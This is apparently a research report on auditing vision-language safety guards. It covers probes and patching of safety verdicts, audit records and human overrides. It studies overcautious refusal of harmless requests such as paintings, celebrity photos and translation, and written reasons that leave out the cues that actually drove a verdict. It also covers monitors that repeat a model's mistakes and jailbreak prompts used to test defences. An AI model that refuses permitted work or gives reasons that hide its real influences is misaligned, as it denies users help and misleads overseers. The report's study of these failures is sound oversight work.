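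The second test changes the reason itself. The tester lets the guard write its reason, stops it before the verdict, replaces "cough drops" with "bleach", and lets it continue. If the verdict changes to "harmful", the wording affected it. Wang and colleagues write that the mistake about the cough drops led Thyme to its wrong verdict. That is plausible, but this experiment would be needed to show it. The tester can also delete some or all of the reasoning steps. Neither version works on a guard that writes its verdict before its reason.

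Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give two reasons for caution about this kind of editing. The model would not have produced the edited reason itself, so its reaction may not reflect how it normally works. The test also assumes that the reason alone determines the answer, but a hidden factor could be causing both the reason and the answer. For example, if the guard's image features still indicate cough drops, it may ignore the edited word and return the same verdict.

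In the third test, the tester changes the object in the picture and leaves the text alone. If the man is holding real cough drops, a guard that had cited the bleach should no longer do so, and its verdict should change unless the captions are harmful by themselves. This test avoids unnatural text but brings back the difficulty of editing pictures cleanly.

### Do models mention the cue that swayed them?

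Balasubramanian and colleagues tested twelve VLMs with planted cues. The models explained their reasoning before answering each of 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. The text cues were a hint at the answer, asterisks around one option, and a change in the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker outline around one box, and a change in which object was on the left.

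Each question had two versions, with the cue pointing to the right answer in one and the wrong answer in the other. The researchers kept only the cues that had a statistically significant effect on a model's accuracy. For questions where the answer followed the cue, they used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning it but setting it aside, or never mentioning it. They counted reasoning as faithful only if it relied on the cue.

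Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, mentioned cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they rarely or never mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right position of an object.

Two further experiments used associations that the models had learned in training. In one, the models judged whether a celebrity's hair was blond, which is more common among women in the dataset. In the other, they judged whether a bird was a land bird or a water bird, with a background that either fitted the bird or didn't. The table shows five of the twelve models. "Fits" means that gender or background pointed to the right answer, "misleads" means that it pointed to the wrong one, and "mentions" is the share of reasons that include gender or background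 as a basis for the answer.

| Model | Hair: fits / misleads | Mentions gender | Bird: fits / misleads | Mentions background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 94% / 88% | 0% | 97% / 49% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92% / 82% | 0% | 98% / 75% | 88% |
| QVQ-72B | 93% / 85% | 1% | 96% / 62% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 93% / 86% | 0% | 96% / 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% / 87% | 0% | 97% / 90% | 70% |

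Only QVQ-72B ever gave gender as a reason, although many models mentioned the person's gender in passing. Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that models cite a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. It seems reasonable to use a lake in the background to identify a bird, but not to use a person's gender to judge their hair colour. They have no theory of why models would behave this way.

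The zeros exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Gender changed accuracy by ten points at most, so it can't have decided most of the answers, and a reason that omits it may often be accurate. The photographs also had no matched pairs, so nobody can tell which answers gender affected. Blond men's hair might simply be harder to classify. In the bird experiment, the background changed accuracy by up to 64 points, so accurate reasons would have mentioned it much more often.

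The results are still concerning for guards because the influences an auditor most needs to find, such as skin colour or a person's clothes, are the ones that would sound unreasonable in a written reason. The experiments did not test guards or refusals, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Whether today's guards behave the same way is therefore unknown, but the same method could test this.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

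Some of the models reasoned correctly towards one answer and then gave the other, which Balasubramanian and colleagues call inconsistent reasoning. One model wrote that the refrigerator looked smaller and further away than the door, and then answered that the refrigerator was closer. Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a sudden reversal may reveal an influence that the written reasoning doesn't mention.

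A developer could look for such reversals in a guard by giving its reason, without the verdict, to a second model and asking what verdict should follow. A person would then review any disagreements. The check has gaps, because reversals were rarer with image cues, which the reasons are least likely to mention. Some reversals in the study may also have been slips, because GPT-4.1 was instructed to count cases where an answer didn't match its option letter.

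Training may also remove the signal that auditors get from contradictions between a guard's reasoning and its verdict. Zhu and colleagues instruct GuardReasoner-Omni to keep its reasoning consistent with its verdicts. The guard could comply by adjusting its reasoning to fit a verdict it was going to give anyway. An auditor would then find fewer contradictions but learn no more about what caused the decision.

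### What an unfaithful reason is still good for

Defenders of written reasons can accept all this and reply that a reviewer doesn't need to know how a guard reached its verdict. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasons are useful because moderators cannot check a score alone. If a guard writes "The man is holding bleach, and the caption calls it medicine", a moderator can check both claims against the meme and apply the policy. If the claims are true and the policy forbids such content, the verdict is justified, however the model reached it. People accept a mathematical proof in the same way, without asking how its author came to believe the theorem.

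This is a good argument when applied to individual refusals, provided that the reviewer looks at the picture. At the error rates above, a reviewer who reads only the text will often accept something false. The guard's accuracy and F1 scores don't show whether written reasons make reviewers more accurate. To test that, one could give two groups of reviewers the same verdicts, include the reasons for only one group, and count the mistakes each group catches.

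The argument is weaker when the verdict is "safe". Two true claims can be enough to justify a refusal, but even a long list of true claims can't show that the guard missed nothing. TCG-RL's reason for flagging the bleach meme made no false claim about the picture, yet it didn't mention the bleach. If the verdict had been "safe", a reviewer who checked every claim would have found nothing wrong.

Checking decisions one at a time also doesn't reveal unequal treatment. Suppose two groups of users each upload 1,000 pictures, and 100 pictures in each group break the rules. The guard catches 90 from the first group and 45 from the second, because it responds partly to skin colour. It refuses no harmless pictures, and each of the 135 refusals comes with a true reason that cites a real violation. A reviewer would uphold every refusal, even though the first group faced twice as many for the same conduct.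 The reasons justify each verdict but omit the influence of skin colour. To detect the unequal treatment, an auditor has to compare refusal rates across groups or test matched pictures that differ only in skin colour.

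## Where inside the model is the safety verdict formed?

A guard model computes its verdict from its internal states, so those states must reflect whatever influenced the verdict, even if the model's written reason omits it. An auditor with access to the states could look for the verdict there. The questions are then at which layer the verdict appears and whether reading it there gives the auditor information that the final answer doesn't.

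### Copying states from one run to another

The main tool is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two similar inputs and copies some internal states from one run into the other. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* applies it to joint risks. One example pairs the question "Can I cross the light now?" with a picture in which the signal allows crossing, and then with a near-copy in which it doesn't. The model is told to answer "Yes" if the picture and question are safe together and "No" otherwise. Before the model writes anything, the researchers take its logits, the raw scores *z* for the two answers, and convert them into *P*, the probability of "Yes" when only those two answers count, as CLUE does for its conditions.

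Patching then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the safe picture and save its state for every token at every layer.
2. Run it on the unsafe picture, but at one layer replace the states of some tokens with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run normally and compute *P* again.

Recovery measures how far the patch moved the verdict:

recovery = [*P*(patched) − *P*(unsafe)] / [*P*(safe) − *P*(unsafe)]

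If *P* is 0.9 for the safe picture, 0.1 for the unsafe one and 0.7 after the patch, recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left *P* unchanged, and 1 means it raised *P* to its value for the safe picture.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that patching finds only the parts of a model that deal with the difference between the two inputs. The crossing pair can show where the model handles the signal, but not where it registers that the user wants to cross, because the question is the same in both runs. For a joint risk, each pair therefore reveals where the model handles one half of the combination.

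SSU-Bench, the dataset built for the study, has 60 image pairs, which share a question, and 57 text pairs, which share an image and differ by one word. For a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, "Can I stand behind the railing?" becomes "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Two annotators independently checked that every image and question was harmless on its own and that the combinations had the intended labels.

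### From the traffic signal to the final token

The researchers tested three VLMs. For the image pairs, they patched either the visual tokens covering the edited region, the key word in the question, or the final input token, whose state the model uses to predict its answer.

In all three models, patching the edited region changed the verdict substantially in early layers and hardly at all in later ones. Patching the final token had almost no effect in the earliest layers, but its effect then rose sharply towards full recovery. Patching the key word had little effect on average. The text pairs showed the same pattern, with the edited word in place of the edited region.

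The table gives the changeover layer, the first layer where copying the final token's state from the safe run into the unsafe run produces an average recovery above 0.5. Layer numbers start at 0.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the language model | 64 | 28 | 48 |
| Image pairs: changeover layer | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Image pairs: recovery one layer earlier / at changeover | 0.086 / 0.513 | 0.068 / 0.526 | 0.394 / 0.903 |
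| Image pairs analysed | 25 | 15 | 25 |
| Text pairs: changeover layer | 45 | 19 | 26 |
| Text pairs: recovery one layer earlier / at changeover | 0.426 / 0.694 | 0.350 / 0.617 | 0.496 / 0.813 |
| Text pairs analysed | 36 | 32 | 26 |

The numbers of pairs are small because the analysis kept only those in which the model had judged both versions correctly. The results therefore describe how these models reach correct verdicts and may not hold for mistakes, which are the cases an auditor most wants to understand.

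Part of the pattern follows from how these models work. The final token is identical in both runs, so before the first layer its state contains nothing about the traffic signal, and copying it can't change the verdict. After the last layer, the model predicts its answer from that state alone, so copying it must copy the verdict. The experiment was needed to find where between these two points the change happens, which is more than halfway through all three models.

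The switch at layer 44 may also be less abrupt than it looks, since the final token could gather evidence steadily over many layers and still appear to switch there. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Adding 2 to the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits raises *P* from 0.7% to 4.7% if the gap starts at −5, but from 27% to 73% if it starts at −1, so they prefer to measure the gap itself. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that the choice of metric and method can change the conclusions.

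A changeover at layer 44 doesn't mean that the model computes the verdict there, because a state copied from a late layer carries the results of all the earlier ones. The study didn't trace the full route from the edited region to the final token. In the text pairs, patching the positions in between one at a time had small effects on average, possibly because the information was spread over several of them.

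A successful patch shows that the copied states are sufficient to change the verdict, but not that they are necessary. The patch inserts evidence for the opposite verdict, which could outweigh evidence that remains elsewhere in the model. An unsuccessful patch is also hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when researchers disrupt the usual ones, which makes the usual ones look less important than they are.

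### A readable verdict can be wrong

The researchers next tried to change a verdict without using the other half of its pair. They shifted the final token's state in the unsafe run along the average difference between safe and unsafe states in all the other pairs. In late layers, this worked about as well as copying the state from the matching safe run, although it sometimes overshot.

A direction computed from other questions, such as whether it is safe to swim somewhere, can change a verdict about crossing the road, so what the two cases share is unlikely to be specific to traffic signals. At least part of the final token's state seems to represent "safe" or "unsafe" in general. An auditor who reads that part learns the verdict but not the reasons for it.

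The same direction can serve as a readout. The researchers scored each state by how far it lay along the direction, then used the AUC to measure how well this score predicted the model's verdict. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen input the model judged safe scores higher than a randomly chosen input it judged unsafe. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They then repeated the calculation with the correct labels in place of the model's verdicts. This test included every pair, even those the model had misjudged.

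| AUC of the readout | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs: model's own verdict | 0.979 | 0.940 | 0.995 |
| Image pairs: correct label | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Text pairs: model's own verdict | 0.997 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Text pairs: correct label | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The figures for the model's verdict come from the changeover layer, and those for the correct label come from the last layer, where they had already levelled off.

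The researchers computed the direction from the correct labels, yet it predicts the model's verdicts better than it predicts those labels. If a model wrongly judges that it is safe to cross, the readout will usually point to "safe" as well. A monitor built on the readout would repeat the model's mistake a few layers earlier, so it would not give an auditor an independent check. The study leaves open whether a correct judgement exists somewhere else in the model.

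As with any probe, the readout may also detect a state that the model doesn't use. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the object tokens influenced the output in the middle layers, where the count was hard to read from them, but not in the final layer, where it was easy to read. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects true statements in a text-only model. Disabling features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe. SSU-Bench avoids part of this problem by using directions computed in the same way to read the verdict and to change it.

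The high AUCs may not carry over to other inputs. The researchers tested each readout on held-out pairs, but those pairs came from the same small dataset and used the same instruction. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new kinds of data.

### Recognising harm without refusing

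The models in SSU-Bench classified questions and never refused any, and for the text pairs they were instructed not to answer. A model that is free to answer might detect a risk and still help, or refuse without detecting one.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of both in three text-only models. They examined the internal state at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole input, which also includes markers that the chat format adds after the request. At each position, they computed the average state for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other states by which average they resembled more:

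*s* = cos(*h*, refused harmful average) − cos(*h*, answered harmless average)

Here *h* is the state and cos is cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way. The model's mistakes are the informative cases, because harmfulness and refusal do not coincide in them. When a model refused a harmless request, its state at the end of the request resembled those for harmless requests, but by the end of the input it resembled those for refused requests. Harmful requests that the model answered mostly showed the reverse.

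To test whether these differences had an effect, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the model normally answers "No". The answer tended to change to "Certainly" when the researchers pushed the states along the harmfulness direction. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push can make a model refuse an ordinary harmless request.

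If VLMs work in a similar way, the model may have refused the painting because it registered the request as harmful, or it may have registered the request as harmless and refused anyway. Better recognition of paintings might fix only the first problem. A harmfulness readout could help tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues' readout classified between 78.5% and 100% of wrongly refused requests as harmless, depending on the model, compared with between 50% and 84.4% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model.

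Harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. An auditor trying to identify what kind of harm a model represented may therefore learn more from its internal state at the end of the request than from its state just before the answer.

Models that take video show a similar gap between recognition and refusal. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked six such models to label the content of harmful videos, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 81% to 96%. The models refused an average of 53% of the time when a harmful video came with an openly harmful question, but only 14% of the time when the question sounded harmless. Some of the answers to harmless-sounding questions may have been appropriate, since a person can ask a reasonable question about a violent video, but a judge model classified nearly half of all responses to these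 questions as harmful. Because the labelling was a separate task, it shows that the models could recognise the content when asked, but not that they did so while answering.

Images can trigger refusals when the text gives the model little information. Li and colleagues found that harmful photographs paired with a neutral request drew refusals between 10% and 93% of the time, depending on the model.

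### "I cannot determine the answer from the image"

Models sometimes decline to answer on the grounds that the picture doesn't show enough. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) studied this in three VLMs in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, where "safety" means caution about unsupported answers. They took 2,000 ordinary questions about what an image shows from each of three standard sets. They asked the models each question twice, once with an instruction simply to answer and once with an instruction to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible.

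Under the plain instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.6 never abstained, and Phi-3-Vision abstained on 4% to 7% of questions, depending on the question set. Under the cautious instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 28% to 56%, Phi-3-Vision on 36% to 44%, and LLaVA-1.6 on only 3% to 13%. In one example, LLaVA gave the time as 11:15 under the plain instruction, but under the cautious one it answered that the time was not visible.

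These rates may be somewhat too high because Gupta and Chakraborty identified abstentions by searching for phrases such as "not visible". When they asked Qwen3-VL whether a picture contained a car, it answered "No" under the plain instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one. The second reply counts as an abstention, although it may mean the same as the first.

They then tested whether the image still influenced the model when it abstained. At each layer, they compared the logit of the first token of the reply for the original picture and for a heavily blurred copy:

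visual influence = *z*(original) − *z*(blurred)

The influence persisted through the layers in abstentions as well as answers, although the captions of the more detailed plots report that it weakened in the deeper layers when Qwen3-VL and LLaVA abstained. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models can still "see" the answer while refusing to give it, but the measurement supports a weaker claim. The first token of an abstention usually starts a phrase such as "Not visible", so the score shows that the picture affects whether the model begins that phrase, not that "11:15" is still present in the model's states. A closer test would give the model the cautious instruction and track the score of the answer it gave in the plain run.

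Their interventions provide better evidence. They altered the models' internal states to make abstention less likely, while leaving the picture, question and cautious instruction unchanged. The models abstained less often and recovered many correct answers, and changes to later layers had the largest effect. These results alone do not show whether such changes affect the rest of a model's behaviour.

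Some of the returning answers were wrong. For Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2, a set of general questions about pictures, correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are present, correct answers rose from 41% to 68% and wrong ones from 3% to 33%, so the additional answers were about as accurate as random guesses. The model's caution suppressed some correct answers but also prevented many mistakes.

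After an intervention, a model may answer correctly without using the image. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) describes an intervention that raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions about vertical position from 58.5% to 79%. The gain was about as large when a blank grey image replaced the real one. Repeating Gupta and Chakraborty's intervention with blank images would show how many of the recovered answers depended on image content.

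The refusal "I cannot determine the answer from the image" is therefore poor evidence of what the model can recognize in the image. In this experiment, the cautious instruction gave the models that sentence to use. If a model answers correctly under the plain instruction but abstains under the cautious one, the instruction caused the abstention, even though the refusal attributes it to the image.

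A reviewer can check such a refusal with the image-swap test described earlier, giving the model a plain instruction with the real picture and again with a blank one. If the model is reliably right only with the real picture, it could use the evidence that its refusal described as missing. If its answers are inconsistent or wrong, the caution was justified. Without this check, a reviewer might advise the user to upload a clearer photograph, which may not help if the instruction caused the refusal.

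## What can an auditor learn from concept-level records?

A reviewer can settle one disputed refusal by rerunning it with another picture or instruction. An auditor judging a system on thousands of requests can't rerun them all, so they need records the system made when it handled them. For the painting of a nude, the log contained one word, "pornography". A module with finer concepts could produce a fuller record, such as this invented one.

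| Field | Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Input reference | Picture 7F3A; "Is this a painting?" | Find the case and rerun it |
| Concept scores | Unclothed person 0.96; photograph 0.58; sexual act 0.04 | See which finding is wrong |
| Thresholds | 0.50 for each concept | See how close the call was |
| Rule and policy version | Refuse if "unclothed person" and "photograph" both hold; version 12 | Tell a wrong finding from a bad rule |
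| Decision | Refuse | Compare it with the rule |
| Evidence cited | A box around the figure | Check the finding against the picture |
| Override | Reviewer changed "photograph" to "no"; system answered | Count corrections for each concept |

The system mistook the painting for a photograph, but only narrowly, since 0.58 is close to the threshold. The rule looks reasonable, so the engineers should work on the "photograph" concept.

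An auditor can also recompute the decision from the recorded scores and the rule. Here two scores exceed their thresholds, so the rule requires a refusal, which matches what happened. If the rule had given "allow" but the system refused, something outside the record must have caused the refusal. A match proves less, because a side path could have produced the same refusal and the scores may contain leaked information.

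The input reference is the hardest field to get right. A rerun requires the picture, but users may not want a company to store the pictures that a safety module flags. The operator could keep only a hash, a short code computed from the file. If a user appeals and supplies the picture again, the operator can use the hash to confirm that it is the same file. But an auditor can't recover a picture from its hash, so an auditor searching for patterns needs at least a sample of stored pictures.

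### Counting errors by category

Suppose a module handles 10,000 requests with images, of which 200 are risky. Its recall is 95%, so it refuses 190 of the risky requests. Its false-positive rate is 3%, so it also refuses 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Harmless requests are so much more common that 61% of the 484 refusals are wrong, even though both rates sound good.

An engineer can't tell from the total where to start. Suppose the module records one of PSA-VLM's six risk types with each refusal, and reviewers then check every refusal.

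| Recorded risk type | Refusals | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal risk | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Privacy | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Misleading content | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Other three types | 74 | 60 | 14 |

Two types account for 85% of the wrong refusals. An operator could now raise the threshold for "privacy" alone. If this released 80 harmless requests and 6 risky ones, the false-positive rate would fall from 3% to 2.2% and recall from 95% to 92%. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the six risky requests were, which the operator can look up in the record.

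The table doesn't show how likely a harmless request of each kind is to be refused. The 110 wrong "privacy" refusals might come from 500 harmless questions about celebrities or from 5,000. The module labels the questions it answers "clean" without recording their subject, so to calculate a rate, an auditor also has to sort the answered requests by subject.

Missed risks are harder to find. The module answered 9,516 requests, and only 10 of them were risky, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 0.5 risky requests on average. Checking the requests that scored just below a threshold may find some of the 10, but it won't find a risk that the module scored near zero.

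Someone also has to decide which refusals are wrong, and people disagree. For the data behind the guard model JudiAct, He and colleagues had two annotators independently choose among allow, warn, review and refuse. The annotators agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases. Only 82 of the disagreements were between "allow" and "refuse", so counts of plainly wrong refusals should be fairly stable. The choice between "allow" and "warn" was much less stable, with 1,468 disagreements.

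### PSA-VLM's false refusals

Liu and colleagues did this kind of error analysis in 2024, when PSA-VLM scored poorly on parts of MME, a general test of yes-or-no questions about pictures. The module had classified many harmless pictures as risky, and its labels showed what it had confused them with. The researchers then adjusted the filter's conditions. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, each out of 200.

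| Subject of the questions | What the module took it for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Privacy risk | 23.2 | 144.1 |
| Film posters | Deceptive advertising | 73.6 | 133.6 |
| Artworks | Pornography, if they showed nudity | 103.3 | 121.2 |
| Translation | Illegal risk, such as a jailbreak | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| Computer code | Illegal risk, such as a jailbreak | 59.2 | 80.0 |
| Arithmetic | Illegal risk, such as a jailbreak | 22.5 | 34.7 |

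The model's total score rose from 1,470.4 to 1,762.7, close to the original LLaVA's 1,773.6. The celebrity and poster scores account for 62% of the net gain. A few scores fell slightly, including reading text in pictures, which went from 140.0 to 132.2.

Whether the celebrity refusals count as errors may depend on the test. One MME question asks whether the actor in a red box is called Hugh Jackman. Liu and colleagues had put pictures of celebrities under "privacy" in their training data, and the module learned that label. On the celebrity questions in RTVLM, which test privacy, the module raised the score from 4.38 to 9.04 out of 10. Treating celebrities as a privacy risk may therefore count as a success on RTVLM and a failure on MME, so an auditor needs the policy version to know which standard applied.

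Liu and colleagues could also have reduced false refusals by training on more harmless pictures. Before they adjusted the filter, raising the number of these pictures from 3,000 to 40,000 increased the MME total from about 1,470 to 1,669. But the module became less accurate at recognising risks as the number grew, so they kept 3,000. The adjusted filter lets through more pictures of celebrities, and may also let through more real invasions of privacy. MME can't measure that, so an auditor would need the recall for each risk type before and after the change.

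### A record with five diagnoses

PSA-VLM's labels describe only the picture. JudiAct gives separate judgements on five dimensions:

- risk visible in the image;
- risk in the combination of image and request;
- malicious or evasive intent;
- a rule that requires some intervention;
- harm in a proposed answer.

JudiAct applies the first four questions when it judges a request and the last when it judges an answer. For each one, it records whether the question is relevant, whether the evidence needed to settle it is available, and whether there is a risk. It can also answer "uncertain".

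In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to lift a crate with a fabric sling and asks what to check in the part pictured, which has torn fibres. The annotators recorded a risk in the image and in the combination of image and request, but no bad intent, and chose "warn". If the user wants the same sling for a lesson with no load, the image still carries a risk but the combination does not, and the right action is "allow". If the picture shows an undamaged part of the sling, the right action before lifting is still "warn", because the rest of the sling might be damaged. An auditor can tell only from the diagnoses that this warning has a different reason from the one for the torn part.

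These records are useful only if the diagnoses are right. The macro-F1 scores given earlier for risk in the combination were 52.74% for JudiAct and 5.97% for Qwen3-VL-4B, the model it was built on. Each is the average of the F1 scores for "risk", "no risk" and "uncertain". Qwen3-VL-4B scored so low partly because it answered "uncertain" in 389 of the 480 cases where the correct label was either "risk" or "no risk". JudiAct did so in 7 of them.

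Those 480 cases form 120 groups of four. Each group pairs two pictures with each of two requests, as in the earlier example of the robot and the hot hob. In 60 of the groups, changing the request affects the risk differently for the two pictures. JudiAct labelled the combination correctly in all four cases for 19 of these 60 groups, while Qwen3-VL-4B did so for none.

Better diagnoses did not lead to better decisions in these 60 groups. JudiAct chose the right action in all four cases in 20 groups, compared with 22 for the larger, untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. He et al. attribute the larger model's result to its tendency to choose "allow", which was correct in 63% of the cases. Across all 120 groups, JudiAct chose correctly in all four cases in 49, compared with 34 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

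### What can evidence produced after a decision prove?

JudiAct first chooses an action, then quotes passages from the request or the rules and draws boxes on the image as evidence, so the evidence can't have influenced the choice. In a test on 32 inputs, JudiAct chose the same actions whether or not it went on to produce evidence.

Such evidence can still show that a decision was justified. If the box contains torn fibres, a reviewer can confirm the damage at a glance. The box might also mark something the model used earlier, but confirming this requires a separate test.

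To test whether the regions JudiAct cites affect its risk label, He and colleagues took 11 pictures with a visible risk and covered the cited box in each with plain grey. They did the same with random boxes of equal size, and had the model judge the picture again each time. Before any covering, JudiAct gave a visible risk an average probability of 60.1%. Covering the cited box lowered this by 7.2 percentage points, while covering random boxes lowered it by 1.0 point. The cited regions therefore had some influence on the risk label, although most of the probability remained without them.

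Covering the cited box had no clear effect on the probability of the correct action. The test therefore supports the claim that the region contributed to the risk label, but not that it led to the warning. With only 11 pictures, the test could have missed a modest effect. It also had too few suitable pictures to check the joint-risk label, where an auditor most needs help.

JudiAct's brief notes come before the action, so they could influence it. When the notes were deleted one at a time, removing the note on how the rules apply lowered macro-F1 for actions on requests by 1.27 points, and removing the note on the facts lowered it by 0.84. Removing the note on conditions had no clear effect, and no deletion clearly affected the judging of answers. The effects are probably small because the model can reread the original input. The averages may also hide individual decisions that changed in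 opposite directions. A false note might do more damage than a missing one, and an auditor could test this by replacing "torn" with "intact" in a note.

Producing the evidence roughly doubled JudiAct's median time per case, from 4.5 to 9.7 seconds, so an operator may prefer to generate it only on request. If the model has been updated since the original decision, the box will show what the new model detects in the old case. The record should therefore include which model version produced the evidence, and when.

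### Finding a cause by changing the words

An auditor can also look for causes without asking the model for evidence. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, a method for text-only models that needs only their outputs. It changes the words of a prompt and measures how much the response changes.

A "concept" here is a content word in the prompt, such as a noun or verb. Suppose a model refuses the question "How do I kill the lights in this room?" The concepts are "kill", "lights" and "room". ConceptX keeps some of them and removes the others or replaces them with neutral words or opposites. It then compares the model's new response with a target text *t*, which can be the original response:

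*v*(*S*) = cos(response to *S*, *t*)

Here *S* is the set of concepts it kept, and cos measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. The importance of a concept *c* is

φ(*c*) = mean *v*(*S*) with *c* − mean *v*(*S*) without *c*

If the model refuses whenever "kill" is present and answers otherwise, "kill" gets a high score and the other words score close to zero.

Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 240 instructions that tend to produce stereotyped answers, each ending with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word among the two most important in more than half the cases. TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every word, did so in fewer than 10%. A high rank doesn't prove that an answer was biased, since a word can legitimately change an answer.

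ConceptX's scores also helped defend the language model Mistral-7B against 1,113 prompts designed to get round its safety training. With no defence, 46.3% of the attacks succeeded. Removing the concept with the highest score lowered this to 24.2%, while removing a random word lowered it to 38.3%. The choice of concept therefore mattered, though some of the benefit came from simply disrupting the prompt. Removing the word that another model, GPT-4o mini, named as responsible worked about as well, with 23.3% of attacks succeeding.

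ConceptX computes its scores by changing the input, so they are direct evidence of what the response depends on, whereas JudiAct's boxes need a further test before they count as such evidence. But ConceptX can miss words such as "not" because it doesn't treat them as concepts. The number of possible sets of concepts also doubles with each added concept, reaching 4,096 with twelve, so the method uses a sample of them. The scores don't show how the model interpreted "kill". Extending the method to pictures would be difficult because images are hard to edit cleanly.

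### What different kinds of access allow

ConceptX suits an outside auditor who can only send requests and read the replies. To answer other questions, an auditor needs the operator's records or access to the model itself.

| Question | Outputs only | Outputs and records | Internal access as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the refusal depend on the picture? | Yes, by swapping it | Yes | Yes |
| Does the system treat matched pictures of two groups differently? | Yes | Yes, and under which label | Yes |
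| Which risk type produces most wrong refusals? | Only if refusals name it | Yes | Yes |
| Did a score barely cross its threshold? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the refusal remain if every label is "clean"? | No | No | Yes |
| At which layer does the verdict appear? | No | No | Yes |

The operator can't edit outputs after the fact, but it supplies the records and may omit or alter those of embarrassing cases. An auditor can check for this by submitting test pictures as an ordinary user and later asking for the records of those requests. If any are missing, or show a decision that differs from the reply the auditor received, the other records are suspect too.

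An auditor needs internal access to run the "clean" label test for a side path. An operator who won't release the model could run the test for the auditor, but the auditor would then have to trust the result. Even with full access, an auditor still needs to test outputs, because a deployed product may have a filter outside the model.

### Does the law require an explanation?

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) seems to fit the painting example. It requires hosting providers, which are services that store information for their users, to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions (reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The duty applies when the provider imposes the restriction because the user's information is illegal or breaks the provider's terms.

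The restrictions listed include removing content, disabling access to it and demoting it. If a user posted the painting on a social network and a safety module removed it as pornography, the network would have to give the user a statement of reasons. PSA-VLM's label "illegal risk" would hardly be specific enough for that statement.

On a plain reading, Article 17 doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal, even if the chatbot's operator counts as a hosting provider. The user supplied the picture, and the system may have treated it as a breach of the terms, but declining to answer a question doesn't remove the picture or hide it from anyone. The case for applying Article 17 would be stronger if the operator also deleted the picture.

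For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires record-keeping (Article 12), information for the organisations that use the system (Article 13), and human oversight (Article 14). Article 86 covers the right to an explanation of decisions that rest on such systems and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A general chatbot that won't discuss a painting would not normally fall under any of these articles. That could change if an employer used the chatbot's safety module to screen job applicants' documents, because the Act treats many recruitment systems as high-risk.

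## How can a person override a safety decision?

In the invented record for the painting, a reviewer changed "photograph" to "no" and the system answered. That fixed one refusal, but the module still scores paintings as it did before, so the next user who uploads a painting of a nude may also be refused. To prevent this, someone has to change a setting that applies to every request, including those nobody has looked at.

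### Four kinds of override

A person can correct one case, change a threshold, switch a category on or off, or rewrite the policy. In the record, the painting scored 0.58 for "photograph", against a threshold of 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.60 would release the painting, but also every other picture of an unclothed person that scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Some of those may be pornographic photographs. Switching off the category would release all pornography. A rewritten policy could exempt art, but this helps only if the module can recognise art.

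The table shows one sensible way to divide authority. The operator is the organisation that runs the product, and the developer is whoever built the model.

| Override | Requests affected | Who might hold it | What the module must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one case | One | A user appeals and a reviewer decides | A finding the reviewer can check, and a decision that follows the corrected value |
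| Change a threshold | All that score between the old and new values | Operator | A separate score for each category, and error rates at several thresholds |
| Switch a category | All in that category | Operator, within limits set by the developer | Categories narrow enough to switch separately |
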